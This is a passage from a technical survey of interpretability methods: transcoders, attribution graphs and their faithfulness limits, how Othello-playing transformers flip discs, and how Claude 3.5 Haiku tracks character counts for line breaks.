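loss = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ · (z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

A transcoder has the same architecture as an SAE, but it is trained to predict the MLP's output from the MLP's input instead of reconstructing that input. Dunefsky and colleagues rated 50 random transcoder features and 50 random SAE features from Pythia-410M without knowing which type each one was. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features.

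Attribution between two transcoders is direct attribution applied to the terms zᵢdᵢ in the earlier transcoder's output. With normalisation frozen, feature i contributes this much to a later feature with encoder direction e_j:

contribution = zᵢ × (dᵢ · e_j)

The activation zᵢ depends on the input, while the dot product depends only on the weights. The table uses invented numbers to illustrate this for a "D4 was just flipped" feature. On the second board, D4 was already black when Black played C4.

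| Earlier feature | Weight factor | Activation, D4 was white | Contribution | Activation, D4 was black | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 has just received a black disc | 1.0 | 2 | 2.0 | 2 | 2.0 |
| D4 was white | 0.8 | 2 | 1.6 | 0 | 0 |
| E4 is black | 0.7 | 2 | 1.4 | 2 | 1.4 |
| Bias | | | −4.0 | | −4.0 |
| Value before the threshold | | | 1.0 | | −0.6 |

The weight factors are the same for every board. The threshold now performs the AND, since no two of the three conditions contribute enough to reach 4. The size of a contribution still doesn't measure how necessary it is. "E4 is black" contributes the least, but the feature would be off without it.

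The same calculation works for input tokens. The dot product of a feature's encoder direction with each token's embedding shows which tokens directly activate the feature. Dunefsky and colleagues found that the highest-scoring tokens for one feature in GPT-2 small's first MLP layer were word endings such as "owsky", "zyk" and "kowski", so the feature seemed to respond to Polish surnames. In Othello-GPT, this method would give one score for each of the 60 possible moves. The scores would leave out anything that reached the feature through attention, including the colours of discs from earlier moves.

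A large weight factor can also connect two features that are never active together. Researchers at Anthropic found most such connections hard to understand in a large dictionary, but the connections became much clearer when the researchers kept only features active on at least 10 of 10,000 addition problems. For a state task, the equivalent would be to keep only features active in the games or stories under study.

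*Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains one SAE on the MLP's input and another on its output, with an extra loss term that encourages sparse connections between the two sets of features. This explicitly links input features to output features across a single layer, whereas a transcoder feature shows only that the layer does some computation related to a concept.

### Cross-layer transcoders and attribution graphs

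Several MLP layers in a row may strengthen the same feature, which makes a trace long and repetitive. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, address this with a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

ŷ(ℓ) = W_dec(1→ℓ) · a(1) + W_dec(2→ℓ) · a(2) + … + W_dec(ℓ→ℓ) · a(ℓ)

Here a(1) holds the activations of the features that read at layer 1, and ŷ(ℓ) is the predicted MLP output at layer ℓ. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders gave a path of length seven containing only Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder reduced them all to features in layer 1.

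When Ameisen and colleagues replaced every MLP in an 18-layer model with their largest cross-layer transcoder, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of test prompts. To study a particular prompt more accurately, they added back the reconstruction errors and fixed the attention weights and normalisation scales at their original values. The modified model then produces exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, but may compute it differently.

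An attribution graph shows the result. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the reconstruction errors and the likely outputs. The strength of a connection is the source's activation times a weight that sums all the direct paths through the residual stream and the fixed attention heads. A feature's incoming connections add up to its value before the threshold. Pruning usually removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the explained share of behaviour by about 20%.

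An error node has outgoing connections but no incoming ones, so a trace that reaches one stops there. With the cross-layer transcoder, 61% of the influence on the output for one prompt came from the input tokens, compared with 37% with ordinary transcoders, and the rest came from error nodes. On a garbled request for malware, almost every node at the garbled words was an error node, and Ameisen and colleagues couldn't find what had triggered the model's refusal. If an error node has a strong connection to a state feature, part of the update may lie in activity the dictionary failed to learn.

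The graph also omits inactive features. When an update replaces one value with another, the graph can therefore show what activated the new value's feature but not what turned off the old one's. Ameisen and colleagues met a similar problem with "can't answer" features, which familiar names suppress. They found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin. The same kind of comparison should reveal suppressed state features if the two inputs differ only in whether the state changes.

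An attribution graph can suggest an intermediate step, but an intervention is needed to confirm it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) tested Qwen-3 models on prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" activated features for saying "a" or "an", which promoted "an". In examples that models had got wrong, multiplying the features for the upcoming noun by five made the correct "an" much more likely. The effect was much weaker when all other features were held fixed, so part of it passed through the features for "a" or "an". The same test could show whether a feature for an event affects the output directly or by first changing a state feature.

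### What fixed attention weights leave out

Attribution graphs share the main limitation of tracing OV paths alone, which is that they don't show why a head attended to a particular token. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a passage that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends in "Aunt", where the model predicts "Sally". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" directly to the prediction, but doesn't show that the head attended to it because the word before it was also "Aunt".

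The graph may miss a state update entirely because it doesn't trace how attention weights are computed. Suppose Box R contains a rabbit and Box S a sock, and the text swaps their contents and then asks what is in R. A head at the final position might put 0.9 of its attention on "sock" and 0.1 on "rabbit", while without the swap these weights would be reversed. If the OV path turns full attention to "sock" into 2 units of evidence for that answer, the graph shows a contribution of 1.8 from "sock". If the swap sentence affects the answer only through the attention weights, the graph shows no contribution from it, even though deleting it would reduce the evidence for "sock" to 0.2.

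Results from Oh and Demberg suggest that Gemma2-9B handles swaps in roughly this way. To check another model, one can run it on the swapped text with attention weights from the unswapped text. If the answer changes back to the one for the unswapped text, the trace must include the QK path, which Kamath and colleagues added to attribution graphs.

Fixing the attention weights causes less error when a head attends to the same positions regardless of the state and an MLP then combines the information it retrieves. Approximate direct contribution and transcoders are best suited to these updates.

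### The risk of a different computation

The main objection to transcoders is that a transcoder can reproduce a layer's output by a different method from the one the layer uses. An SAE describes what an activation contains, and there may be several useful ways to do that. But a transcoder's features are supposed to show how the layer computes its output, so they give a wrong explanation if the transcoder uses a different method.

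Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, built a simple case in which this happens. The original network takes the absolute value of each coordinate separately, using two neurons per coordinate:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

A transcoder trained on varied inputs found these neurons. But when 5% of the training inputs were the same point, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), the transcoder also learned a feature that detected p and produced the whole answer. The original network has no such feature. The sparsity penalty favours this feature because it replaces three active features with one.

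A simplified version with only the first three coordinates shows why that matters. Suppose the memorising feature has activation ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and adds that amount to every coordinate.

| Input | Original network | Memorising feature |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (1, 1, 0.5) | (1, 1, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) |

The two agree on the repeated input. On the other, changing the third coordinate wrongly changes the first two as well.

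Repeated inputs are common in games. Othello has only four possible opening moves, so a transcoder could learn one feature for the entire board after C4. Tracing that feature would lead directly to the move, even if the transformer had used the colours of D4 and E4 to determine that the disc should flip. Unusual mid-game positions would be a better test.

Cross-layer transcoders can also skip intermediate steps in a computation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a small logical network with a known multi-step mechanism, whose behaviour the cross-layer transcoder reproduced with a sum of one-step mechanisms. The paper attributes this to common sparsity penalties. The penalty in *Circuit Tracing* shows how this can happen, because it depends on the combined length of all of a feature's decoder vectors. If a feature already writes a vector of length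 1 to one layer, adding another of length 1 to a later layer raises the combined length to √2, or about 1.41. Using a separate, equally strong feature in the later layer would bring the total to 2.

This could hide an update's dependence on the old state. An early feature might write "D4 was white" to one layer and "D4 was just flipped" to another, so the graph would show no connection from the first to the second. Comparing the graph with one made from ordinary transcoders would help detect this shortcut, because an ordinary transcoder has to reproduce each MLP's output from that MLP's own input.

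### Matching the Jacobian

One proposed remedy is to make the transcoder respond to small changes in its input as the original layer does. The Jacobian, J, is the matrix of those responses. Each entry says how much one output coordinate changes per unit of change in one input coordinate. At (1, 1, 1), the absolute-value network's Jacobian has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, because each output depends only on its own input. The memorising feature's Jacobian has ones everywhere. Olah adds the difference to the training loss:

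penalty = ‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²

Calculating this in full would take a lot of compute, but comparing the two responses to random directions gives an estimate with much less. In the toy model, the penalty removed the memorising feature but left some of the others slightly misaligned.

Olah describes these results as very preliminary and gives reasons not to demand a perfect match. A transcoder might match the Jacobian artificially by using features that have large weights but are barely active, which changes the Jacobian with little loss of sparsity. The original layer's Jacobian may also include side effects of superposition. If a feature is spread over ten neurons that also help to represent other things, activating it makes the layer slightly sensitive to those things too, and a good explanation should leave that sensitivity out.

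In trained language models, the Jacobians of transcoders match those of the MLP layers poorly. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, measured the cosine similarity between the two for Gemma 3 4B, using public transcoders. In layer 22 it was about 0.3. Nearly all of this similarity came from transcoder features that closely resembled single neurons in both their encoder and decoder directions. With only the other features, the similarity was about 0.05.

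This suggests that those other features may not describe how the layer works, although superposition could account for part of the low score. Shabalin and Piotrowski also tested only small changes to the input, while switching a disc from white to black is a large one. Ameisen and colleagues made larger changes by intervening on features in both the original model and their replacement model. One layer later, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the difference between the models grew considerably over later layers. A short path through a graph is therefore more trustworthy than a long one.

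*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* splits a model's weights into pieces that add up to the original weights, so the method needs no substitute layer. It trains the pieces so that, for each input, a small set of them reproduces the output even when an adversary chooses which of the others to remove. In a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, this gave a better trade-off between sparsity and accuracy than ordinary or cross-layer transcoders. Applying the method to a state-tracking model would be a useful comparison, since the pieces come from the weights that perform the update.

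### Tracing the original neurons

Neurons are also part of the original model, so tracing them introduces no reconstruction error. Arora and colleagues found that the method of assigning credit affects how many neurons an explanation needs. They first used integrated gradients, which averages a neuron's effect as its activation changes gradually from its value on one input to its value on another. With this method, neuron circuits for subject-verb agreement were still somewhat larger than SAE feature circuits.

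A method called RelP closed the gap. It fixes the neuron gates, as approximate direct contribution does, along with the attention weights and normalisation scales. It then multiplies the difference in a neuron's activation between the two inputs by the gradient of the output in this simplified model:

credit = (activation on input 1 − activation on input 2) × gradient

RelP needed one backward pass through the model, while integrated gradients needed ten. RelP's simplifications affect only the choice of neurons, because Arora and colleagues tested each circuit in the original model, setting every neuron outside the circuit to its average activation. The circuit of about 200 neurons passed this test. When they instead set the neurons in that circuit to their averages, the model lost almost all of its preference for the correct verb.

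A second experiment required an intermediate value that didn't appear in the text. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. RelP selected 257 neurons, and the researchers picked out 23 with informative descriptions and sorted them into six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state. Changing the "state" group didn't alter the top answer, so a plausible description and high credit weren't enough to show that a group mattered. The need to select neurons by hand also shows how hard it still is to interpret a full neuron circuit.

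Studies disagree about how neurons compare with transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues set all weak neuron activations to zero and found that both kinds of transcoder clearly beat neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski got a similar result at first. They then trained a single linear map to correct the output of the remaining neurons, and this kept the model's predictions closer to the original than transcoders did. Transcoders still reconstructed the layer's output more accurately, so some of what they capture seems to have little effect on predictions.

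Many transcoder features match single neurons. Across 13 public transcoders, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that these features accounted for a large share of feature activity in late layers, often more than half. Most of the features that reappeared with a different random seed were also of this kind. In Llama 3.1 8B, transcoder features that matched known arithmetic neurons were the only ones with a strong effect on addition. Removing their contributions lowered accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%.

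Transcoder features isolated specific and rare patterns better than neurons did. For 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature responded most strongly to the phrase itself in 75.6% of cases, while the best neuron almost never did. A flip on one square is similarly specific, so a transcoder may have a feature for it even if the transformer spreads the computation over several neurons. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) also found that transcoders recovered a known MLP's output directions better than SAEs did.

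A researcher who finds such a feature can still trace it to neurons by taking the dot product of each neuron's contribution to the MLP output with the feature's decoder direction, once for a move that flips the disc and once for a move that doesn't. If a few neurons account for most of the difference between the two moves, they are good candidates for the neurons that update the state. If the difference is spread over hundreds of neurons and the feature disappears when the transcoder is retrained, the whole MLP layer is a safer unit to test.

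## A worked example: how a model trained on Othello flips a disc

He et al. traced one flip from the moves that caused it to the updated board, using attribution through both attention heads and MLP layers. Their model is a smaller version of Othello-GPT, with six layers, a 128-dimensional residual stream and about 1.2 million parameters. It predicts legal moves with 99.5% accuracy. Each attention and MLP output has its own dictionary of 1,024 features.

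Other researchers have studied the same process in the standard eight-layer model, mostly by using probes and examining individual neurons. Their results partly agree with this circuit but are less clear-cut.

### Three moves on a diagonal

In the game that He and colleagues examined, White played on d-2 at move 6, Black on c-3 at move 7 and White on b-4 at move 8. Letters stand for rows and numbers for columns, so the three squares lie on a diagonal. The disc on b-4 encloses the one on c-3, which turns white. (One of the paper's diagrams numbers the columns one lower, so the same square appears there as c-2.)

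He et al. call a disc "mine" if it belongs to the player who has just moved, the reverse of the usual convention for Othello-GPT, so the table gives the actual colours. L1M379 is feature 379 in the dictionary for layer 1's MLP output, and an "A" in place of the "M" means attention. Layer numbers start at zero, so layer 1 is the second layer.

| Feature | Active at | What it represents |
|---|---|---|
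| L0A629 and two similar features | Move 8 | The three moves on the diagonal, one each |
| L1M379 | Move 8 | c-3 and d-4 are white |
| L1M179 | Move 6 | d-2 is white |
| L1M755 | Move 7 | c-2, d-3 and e-4 are black |
| L2A474 | Move 8 | The colours of all six of these squares |

The flip happens in the first two layers. At move 8, heads in the first attention layer retrieve the moves on d-2, c-3 and b-4 and write a feature for each that records whose move it was. One head writes all three features, and a second head also contributes to one of them. The second MLP layer then combines the three features. If the colours along the line are white, black, white, the disc in the middle must now be white, and the MLP writes the feature that records this. He et al. describe this step as an AND. They found its inputs by fixing each neuron's gate, and the three first-layer features contributed the most.

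The model can infer a move's colour from its position in the transcript because Black and White usually alternate. He et al. saw the model use position this way in a second-layer head that attends to the opponent's moves. When they split one of the head's attention scores into pairs of features, the largest terms came from the position embeddings and from features for the colour of the move at each of the two tokens.

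This flip meets the strict definition of an update, since the result depends on the new move and on the colours of two older discs. But it is an unusually easy case, because the players placed all three discs in the last three moves, and until White's last move each disc still had the colour of the player who placed it. The model could therefore work out the old state from the tokens, without a stored board. If a disc had already flipped several times, the model would need a record of those flips.

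### Adding the rest of the board

The third attention layer brings in such a record. Its most active feature at move 8 covers six squares, and the three largest contributors to it come from different positions in the transcript. Head 5 passes on the newly computed colours of c-3 and d-4 from move 8 itself and retrieves the colour of d-2 from move 6. Head 2 retrieves the three black discs from move 7.

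The model needs two heads because its labels depend on who has just moved. White made moves 6 and 8, so a white disc has the same label at both moves, and head 5 can copy the label unchanged. Black made move 7, so the labels stored there are reversed relative to move 8, and head 2 has to swap them. Based on the attention patterns, He and colleagues suspect that head 5 generally attends to moves by the player who has just moved, and head 2 to moves by the opponent.

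For each of the three contributors, one head did nearly all the work. Its share is:

share = contribution through this head / total contribution through all heads

The shares were 110%, 105% and 113%. A share exceeds 100% when the other heads' contributions add up to a negative number. If one head contributes 1.10 and the others add up to −0.10, the total is 1.00 and the first head's share is 110%. In all three cases, the other heads' contributions were close to zero.

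These figures show how much of each contributor passes through each head, but they don't measure how much of the six-square feature's activation the circuit explains. He and colleagues acknowledge that the three contributors account for only a small part of it. Most of the remaining contributors have the same or nearly the same meaning, which they attribute to redundancy in the model. Each position has roughly 1,000 active features across all the dictionaries, so many small contributions could add up to a large one.

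The dictionaries may be responsible for some of that redundancy. He et al. think they may have set the sparsity penalty too low. Reconstruction was almost perfect, but about 75% of the features in each dictionary never became active. They also say they chose clean, representative cases, and that their analysis applies to particular inputs and doesn't give a general understanding of the model. They traced the circuit without patching, so they didn't test what happens to the flip if one of the three first-layer features is missing.

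A head that copies the board from an earlier move can copy outdated colours. At move 7, for example, c-3 was still black. He et al. suggest that newer information usually outweighs the outdated information, and that the model may make a wrong prediction when it doesn't.

### A neuron that guesses along a line

The working note *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours* started from a probe on the eight-layer model. In one game, the probe gave "mine" and "theirs" about equal probability for C4 after layer 0, but correctly classified it as "theirs" after layer 1. (By the usual convention, "theirs" means the player who has just moved.) Along the direction for "C4 is mine", layer 1's attention contributed 0.19 and its MLP −0.77, so the MLP made the change.

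The largest part of the change, about 37%, came from a single neuron, L1N421. Its output vector marks B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs". These squares run inwards in a line from A4, the edge square where the latest move had placed a disc. About 60% of the neuron's activation came from signals that A4 had been played, either directly from the token's embedding or through a first-layer neuron that detects the move. Multiplying the two figures gives the note's estimate that the rule "A4 was just played, so mark the squares next to it as theirs" accounts for 20–25% of the change. The rest of the neuron's activation came mainly from first-layer attention, spread about evenly over the heads, and remains unexplained.

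Playing A4 doesn't always capture those squares, so the note checked what the neuron did when A4 was played in 50 games:

| B4 and C4 after the move | Games | Neuron | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both belong to the player who moved | 37 | Fires | Yes |
| One is empty | 6 | Stays silent | Yes |
| Both are occupied, but at least one belongs to the other player | 7 | Fires | No |

Another neuron, L0N377, is active if B4 has not yet been played, and it stops L1N421 from firing. Three first-layer heads supply the information about whether B4 has been played by copying it from the B4 token. A companion note, *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank*, describes a similar mechanism for empty squares in general, in which first-layer heads pass later positions information about which squares already have a disc.

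L1N421 responds to whether B4 and C4 are occupied, but not to who owns them. It fired in 44 games and was correct for both squares in 37 (84%). In the other seven, the model reached the correct colours later, usually by layer 3 or 4.

Cao and colleagues say they found a circuit for the outflanking rule. That seems too generous a description of this neuron, because outflanking a disc depends on colour. If B4's old colour were changed so that A4 no longer captured it, L1N421 would still fire. The neuron detects the move, which is a good but imperfect predictor of the flip.

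The note conjectures that Othello-GPT computes the board state by adding up a very large number of such rules, which is called the "bag of heuristics" account. Individual rules can be unreliable because later layers can correct their errors.

### Copying colours from earlier moves

*Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, which reports the results of a bachelor's thesis, examines what the attention layers contribute. Most heads in the eight-layer model attend only to the current player's moves or only to the opponent's, a finding the thesis credits to *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023). Attention patterns hardly vary between games, and the heads usually attend less to earlier moves.

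The thesis proposes that these heads copy each disc's colour from earlier moves, swapping the label where necessary. The signal is strongest from positions where the disc had just flipped. Since recent moves also get more attention, the result is approximately the colour the disc took when it last flipped. The head takes something like a weighted average over the last ten or so moves, rather than looking up one past board, which lets the model correct errors in any one of them.

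One example shows copying and flipping within the same layer. The latest move in a game had flipped D3, and the update depended on the disc's old colour, which was initially represented incorrectly. Before layer 1's attention, the probe read D3 as "theirs". The attention heads used information from the position three moves earlier, where D3 had last flipped, and changed the reading to "mine". The MLP then marked D3 as flipped and changed the reading back to "theirs". Comparing the readings only before and after the layer would have missed both steps, because the two readings were the same.

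To test the copying account, the thesis kept only the average activation and the parts of the residual stream that carry a disc's colour and whether it had just flipped. It passed these through the attention layers and compared the colours they wrote with those they wrote from the full stream. Over 64,000 games, the two agreed 81.8% of the time, and up to 97% for some combinations of layer, position and square. Keeping only the information about flips gave 76.8% agreement. Guessing would be right fairly often, since there are only two colours. The thesis calls its circuit a rough approximation of what the attention layers do.

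Part of the training signal favors keeping a board that later positions can copy. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) studied squares that don't affect which moves are legal next. They trained an Othello model and split each training update into three parts, according to how the loss depended on the activation at a given position. The part from predicting the next move had no clear effect on how well the model represented these squares. The part from later positions attending back to the given position improved the representation, and the part from using the same weights elsewhere improved it more. Copying can therefore explain only some of the training signal. Probes also read these squares less accurately than squares that mattered for the next move.

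### A failed test of flipping neurons

The MLP's change to D3 came from neuron L1N1411, which looks much more like a proper flipping rule than L1N421 does. According to its weights, it responds when a disc on F5, G6 or H7 captures a diagonal line ending at C2, where the player who moved already has a disc. The thesis tested whether such neurons could account for flips in general.

The thesis defined a rule by the square at the end of the line, the direction and the number of discs to flip. A neuron counted as following a rule if its average activation was at least 0.17 higher when the rule applied. For each move, the thesis kept the neurons that followed a rule that applied and set the others to their average activations. If the theory was right, the remaining neurons should have flipped the correct discs.

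The results were no better than after replacing every neuron, except in later layers, where the method left many neurons untouched. The same test worked on the example with L1N1411. The thesis calls the poor results mild evidence against the idea that individual neurons carry out interpretable rules, but notes that only one set of rules was tested, that the threshold was lenient and that the code may have contained a bug. Another possible explanation is that the flips rely on neurons like L1N421, which the test could have removed because they match no complete flipping rule.

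### Decision trees for neurons

In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained one decision tree per neuron to predict its activation from the contents of every square, the latest move and which discs had just flipped. Each tree was at most four decisions deep. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of the 2,048 neurons, or about 45%. Most of the rule-like neurons were in layers 5 and 6, and many detected a pattern that makes a particular move legal.

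When Singh and colleagues replaced these neurons with the output of their trees, the model still predicted legal moves accurately. Removing the neurons or fixing them at their average values sharply reduced its accuracy, especially in layers 5 and 6.

A second, more specific test used two patterns for each of the 60 playable squares. Each pattern would make a move there legal, such as a line of discs along a diagonal or one along a row. The test set the neurons for one pattern to zero, then measured the effect in positions with only that pattern and in positions with only the other.

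| Effect on the move's probability | Pattern whose neurons they removed | Other pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall | 0.057 | 0.031 |
| Fell below 10% of its original value | 28.7% of cases | 9.4% |
| Fell below 1% of its original value | 5.8% of cases | 1.5% |

Leaving out the 12 squares next to the centre widened the last gap to 7.7% against 0.76%. The neurons therefore contribute to the patterns their trees describe. But in most cases the move kept more than a tenth of its probability, and Singh and colleagues conclude that they have not found all the mechanisms involved.

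The trees are better at showing how the model reads the board than how the model changes it. They take the updated board and the list of flipped discs as inputs, so a tree can show that a neuron fires when G2 has flipped, but not whether the neuron caused the flip. Singh and colleagues examined the four neurons that best predicted a flip on G2. Two of them wrote "G2 is theirs" to the residual stream, as neurons that update the board should. The other two did something else related to G2. The trees may also miss long captures, since a move that flips three discs in a line depends on at least five squares.

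### Where each finding fits

| Role | Six-layer model | Eight-layer model |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the event | First-layer attention features for recent moves | The first-layer neuron for A4; much of what L1N421 does |
| Changing the stored state | The second-layer MLP feature for c-3 | L1N1411, and the two neurons that mark G2 as "theirs" after a flip |
| Copying the state forward | Heads 2 and 5 in the third attention layer | The heads that copy colours |
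| Reading the state | Features for legal moves in the last MLP layer | Rule-like neurons in layers 5 and 6 |

The second row matters most for a study of updates, but its evidence is the weakest. That evidence consists of one flip traced by attribution, one neuron whose role in a flip is supported by a single test, and two neurons identified from what they respond to and what they write. The strongest interventions concern how the model reads the board.

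### What the features added

He et al. say that their dictionaries found every type of feature that earlier researchers had found with probes, but the dictionary features did not reveal new kinds of information about the board. They were also not necessary for tracing, since the studies of the eight-layer model used probes to follow colours through heads and down to single neurons.

Probes may be the better tool for a single square. Singh and colleagues removed the two directions that a probe uses for each square after layer 5, then trained a new probe. The new probe's accuracy was 33%, which is chance for three options, compared with 99.4% before the removal. At that layer, the model seems to hold only one linear copy of the board, which the original probe had found. A dictionary can divide that copy among many features, as the redundancy in He and colleagues' circuit shows.

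Features helped with the intermediate steps that nobody had thought to label. A researcher would have to guess that the model groups six particular squares before training a probe for them, but the dictionary supplied the group without labels. Features also broke the input to the flip into three specific moves. The working note on L1N421 stopped here, without explaining the contribution from first-layer attention. Training a dictionary on that attention output would be a natural next step and allow a direct comparison of the two methods on the same model.

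### One algorithm or many heuristics

As in the permutation task, the model has too few layers to apply the moves one at a time. The probe results in the thesis are consistent with this limit. At each layer, the probes decode the board accurately up to some point in the game and less accurately after it. The model may therefore compute the same kind of flip in different layers early and late in a game.

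The way the model stores the board seems systematic. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) replaced the separate probes for each square with one that combines a vector for the square and a vector for its contents. This probe was also about 99% accurate, and using it to change the board changed the model's predictions as expected. Neighbouring rows and columns had neighbouring vectors, although the model was never given a description of the board. The probe still used 52 dimensions to distinguish 64 squares, so the reduction was modest.

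Chawla and colleagues found a similarly small circuit in a model trained on both standard Othello and a variant that flips only the outermost discs in a line. The model used nearly the same board representation for both games. The layer 4 MLP added a signal on the squares where the two rules lead to different colours, and one head in layer 5 passed it on. Of the probability the model gave to moves legal in only one of the games, 48% was on moves legal only in standard Othello. Steering the circuit towards the variant reduced that share to 1%. So the choice between two update rules can depend on a few components, even if the flips themselves depend on many.

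The evidence suggests that the model flips discs using many local rules. L1N421 responds to one line of squares regardless of colour, and later layers correct its mistakes, which would be strange in a model with a general procedure for capturing discs. The circuit found by He and colleagues is consistent with this, because an AND over three particular squares is also a local rule, though a more accurate one. Both kinds of rule can operate on a board that the model stores and copies uniformly.

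But nobody has yet written down a set of rules that reproduces the flips. An attempt in the thesis failed. Singh and colleagues' trees don't provide a full set either, because they replaced only the neurons that passed a threshold, and few did in the early layers, where the model computes most of the board. Until such a set exists, "many heuristics" is a better description of the examples researchers have studied closely than of the whole model.

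## States that vary continuously: character counts and beliefs

An Othello square is mine, theirs or empty, so a dictionary can have one feature for each value. Other states vary by degree, such as the number of characters on a line so far or the probability that a hidden process is in a particular state. A sparse dictionary usually covers such a quantity with overlapping features, each active over part of the range. A small change in the quantity then shows up as changes in several features at once.

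*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of a continuously varying state. It examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, predicts line breaks in text with a fixed maximum line width.

### Features for a character count

The latent state is the number of characters since the last newline. Each token adds its length, and a newline resets the count to zero. The model has to learn each token's length because the input doesn't include it. To predict a newline, the model also needs the maximum line width and the length of the next word.

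One of the test prompts, wrapped at 50 characters, ends with "element with atomic number 13, also called". That is 42 characters, and the completion "aluminum." needs ten more, including the space before it, so the model should start a new line. A shorter name, such as "tin", would fit.

Gurnee and colleagues first tried probes and patching without features, and made little progress. They didn't yet know that the model keeps the count separate from the line width, or that it represents the width only at newlines. An attribution graph revealed both quantities. They then wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and measured how features in a large crosscoder responded to the count. Ten features had smooth, hill-shaped responses. Two were active at "called", one for counts of about 35–55 and the other for about 45–65. Features for higher counts covered wider ranges.

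The average activations for the 150 possible counts formed a curve. The count has only one degree of freedom, but the curve twists through several dimensions, six of which captured 95% of its variance. Researchers call such a curve a feature manifold. The ten features together reproduced the curve closely, though the reconstruction had slight kinks near each feature's direction.

Linear regression also predicted the count from the activations, with an R² of 0.985, but the counts need not lie along a straight line. If they did, the model would need very long vectors for high counts or very small gaps between neighbouring counts. A curve can keep neighbouring counts apart without making the vectors much longer.

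### One rotation, many edges

A circle is the simplest example of such a curve. Suppose each character moves the state 3° around a circle, and a dictionary has features A, B, C and D pointing at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°. Each feature's activation is the dot product of its direction with the state, or zero if the product is negative. These four features reconstruct every point on the circle exactly.

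| Count | Angle | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30° | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 60° | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | 90° | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | 120° | 0 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0 |

Adding ten characters always rotates the state by 30°, but the first rotation lowers feature A's activation and raises B's, while the last lowers B's and raises C's. Each new activation depends on all four old ones, so describing the rotation takes 16 weights. With ten features, it could take 100. A feature-level description can therefore be correct and still obscure a simple operation. Gurnee and colleagues call this extra complication a "complexity tax".

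### How attention heads build the count

A single head could count characters by attending to the last newline by default and moving a small, fixed amount of attention α to each later token:

write = α × (length 1 + length 2 + length 3 + …) × d

Here d is one fixed direction, so the head's writes all lie on a straight line. The write grows in proportion to the count, but only up to 1/α tokens, at which point all of the head's attention is allocated.

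Claude 3.5 Haiku uses several heads that stop attending to the newline at different distances from it. One first-layer head attends to the newline for about four tokens, and meanwhile promotes counts of 5–20 and suppresses counts of 30–80. It then spreads its attention over recent tokens, and its default estimate becomes about 40 characters, which it lowers if those tokens are short and raises if they are long.

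Each first-layer head's average output lies almost on a straight line, but the lines point in different directions and their sum is curved. Five first-layer heads together predicted the character count with an R² of 0.93, and 11 heads across the first two layers reached 0.97. Gurnee and colleagues found that attention outputs affected the count representation four times as much as MLP outputs did, so they left the MLPs out of this part of the analysis.

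The first-layer heads estimate the character count from scratch at every token, because they read token embeddings, which contain no earlier count. Second-layer heads then use token lengths to refine that estimate. A search for one component that adds the latest token's length to the previous count would therefore probably fail.

### Comparing the count with the line width

Other heads, which Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads, estimate how much room is left on the line. Their QK paths rotate the curve for the current count relative to the curve for line width, so a count matches a slightly larger width. This makes the heads attend strongly to the previous newline when the line is nearly full. In the residual stream, the cosine similarity between probe directions for the two quantities never exceeds about 0.25. After one boundary head's QK transformation, the highest similarities are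 close to 1, while a random head in the same layer produces almost no pattern.

In the circle example, a head that rotates the count by 15° has this match score:

score = cos(3° × characters remaining − 15°)

The score is highest with five characters remaining. It is 0.97 with either zero or ten remaining, so this head alone can't distinguish a full line from one with room for a short word, but a second head with a different rotation can. One of Claude 3.5 Haiku's boundary heads likewise gives similar outputs for five and 17 characters remaining. The heads in each set respond most at different distances, and their combined output distinguishes the whole range.

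This comparison takes place in the QK path, so Gurnee and colleagues had to attribute the attention scores to pairs of features to find it. The largest contributions came from a feature for a current count of 35–50 characters and one for a previous line of 40–60 characters.

Later layers compare the remaining space with the length of the predicted next word. The model represents these two quantities in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate cases where the word fits from cases where it doesn't. A boundary calculated from average activations predicted real line breaks with an AUROC of 0.91. Some of the errors came from the model's uncertainty about the next word.

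### Changing the count

To test whether the model uses the curve, Gurnee and colleagues removed its subspace from one early layer. This had a large effect on the model's loss only where the next token was a newline. They also changed the apparent count in the aluminum prompt by swapping average activations:

new activation = old activation − average for the original count + average for the chosen count

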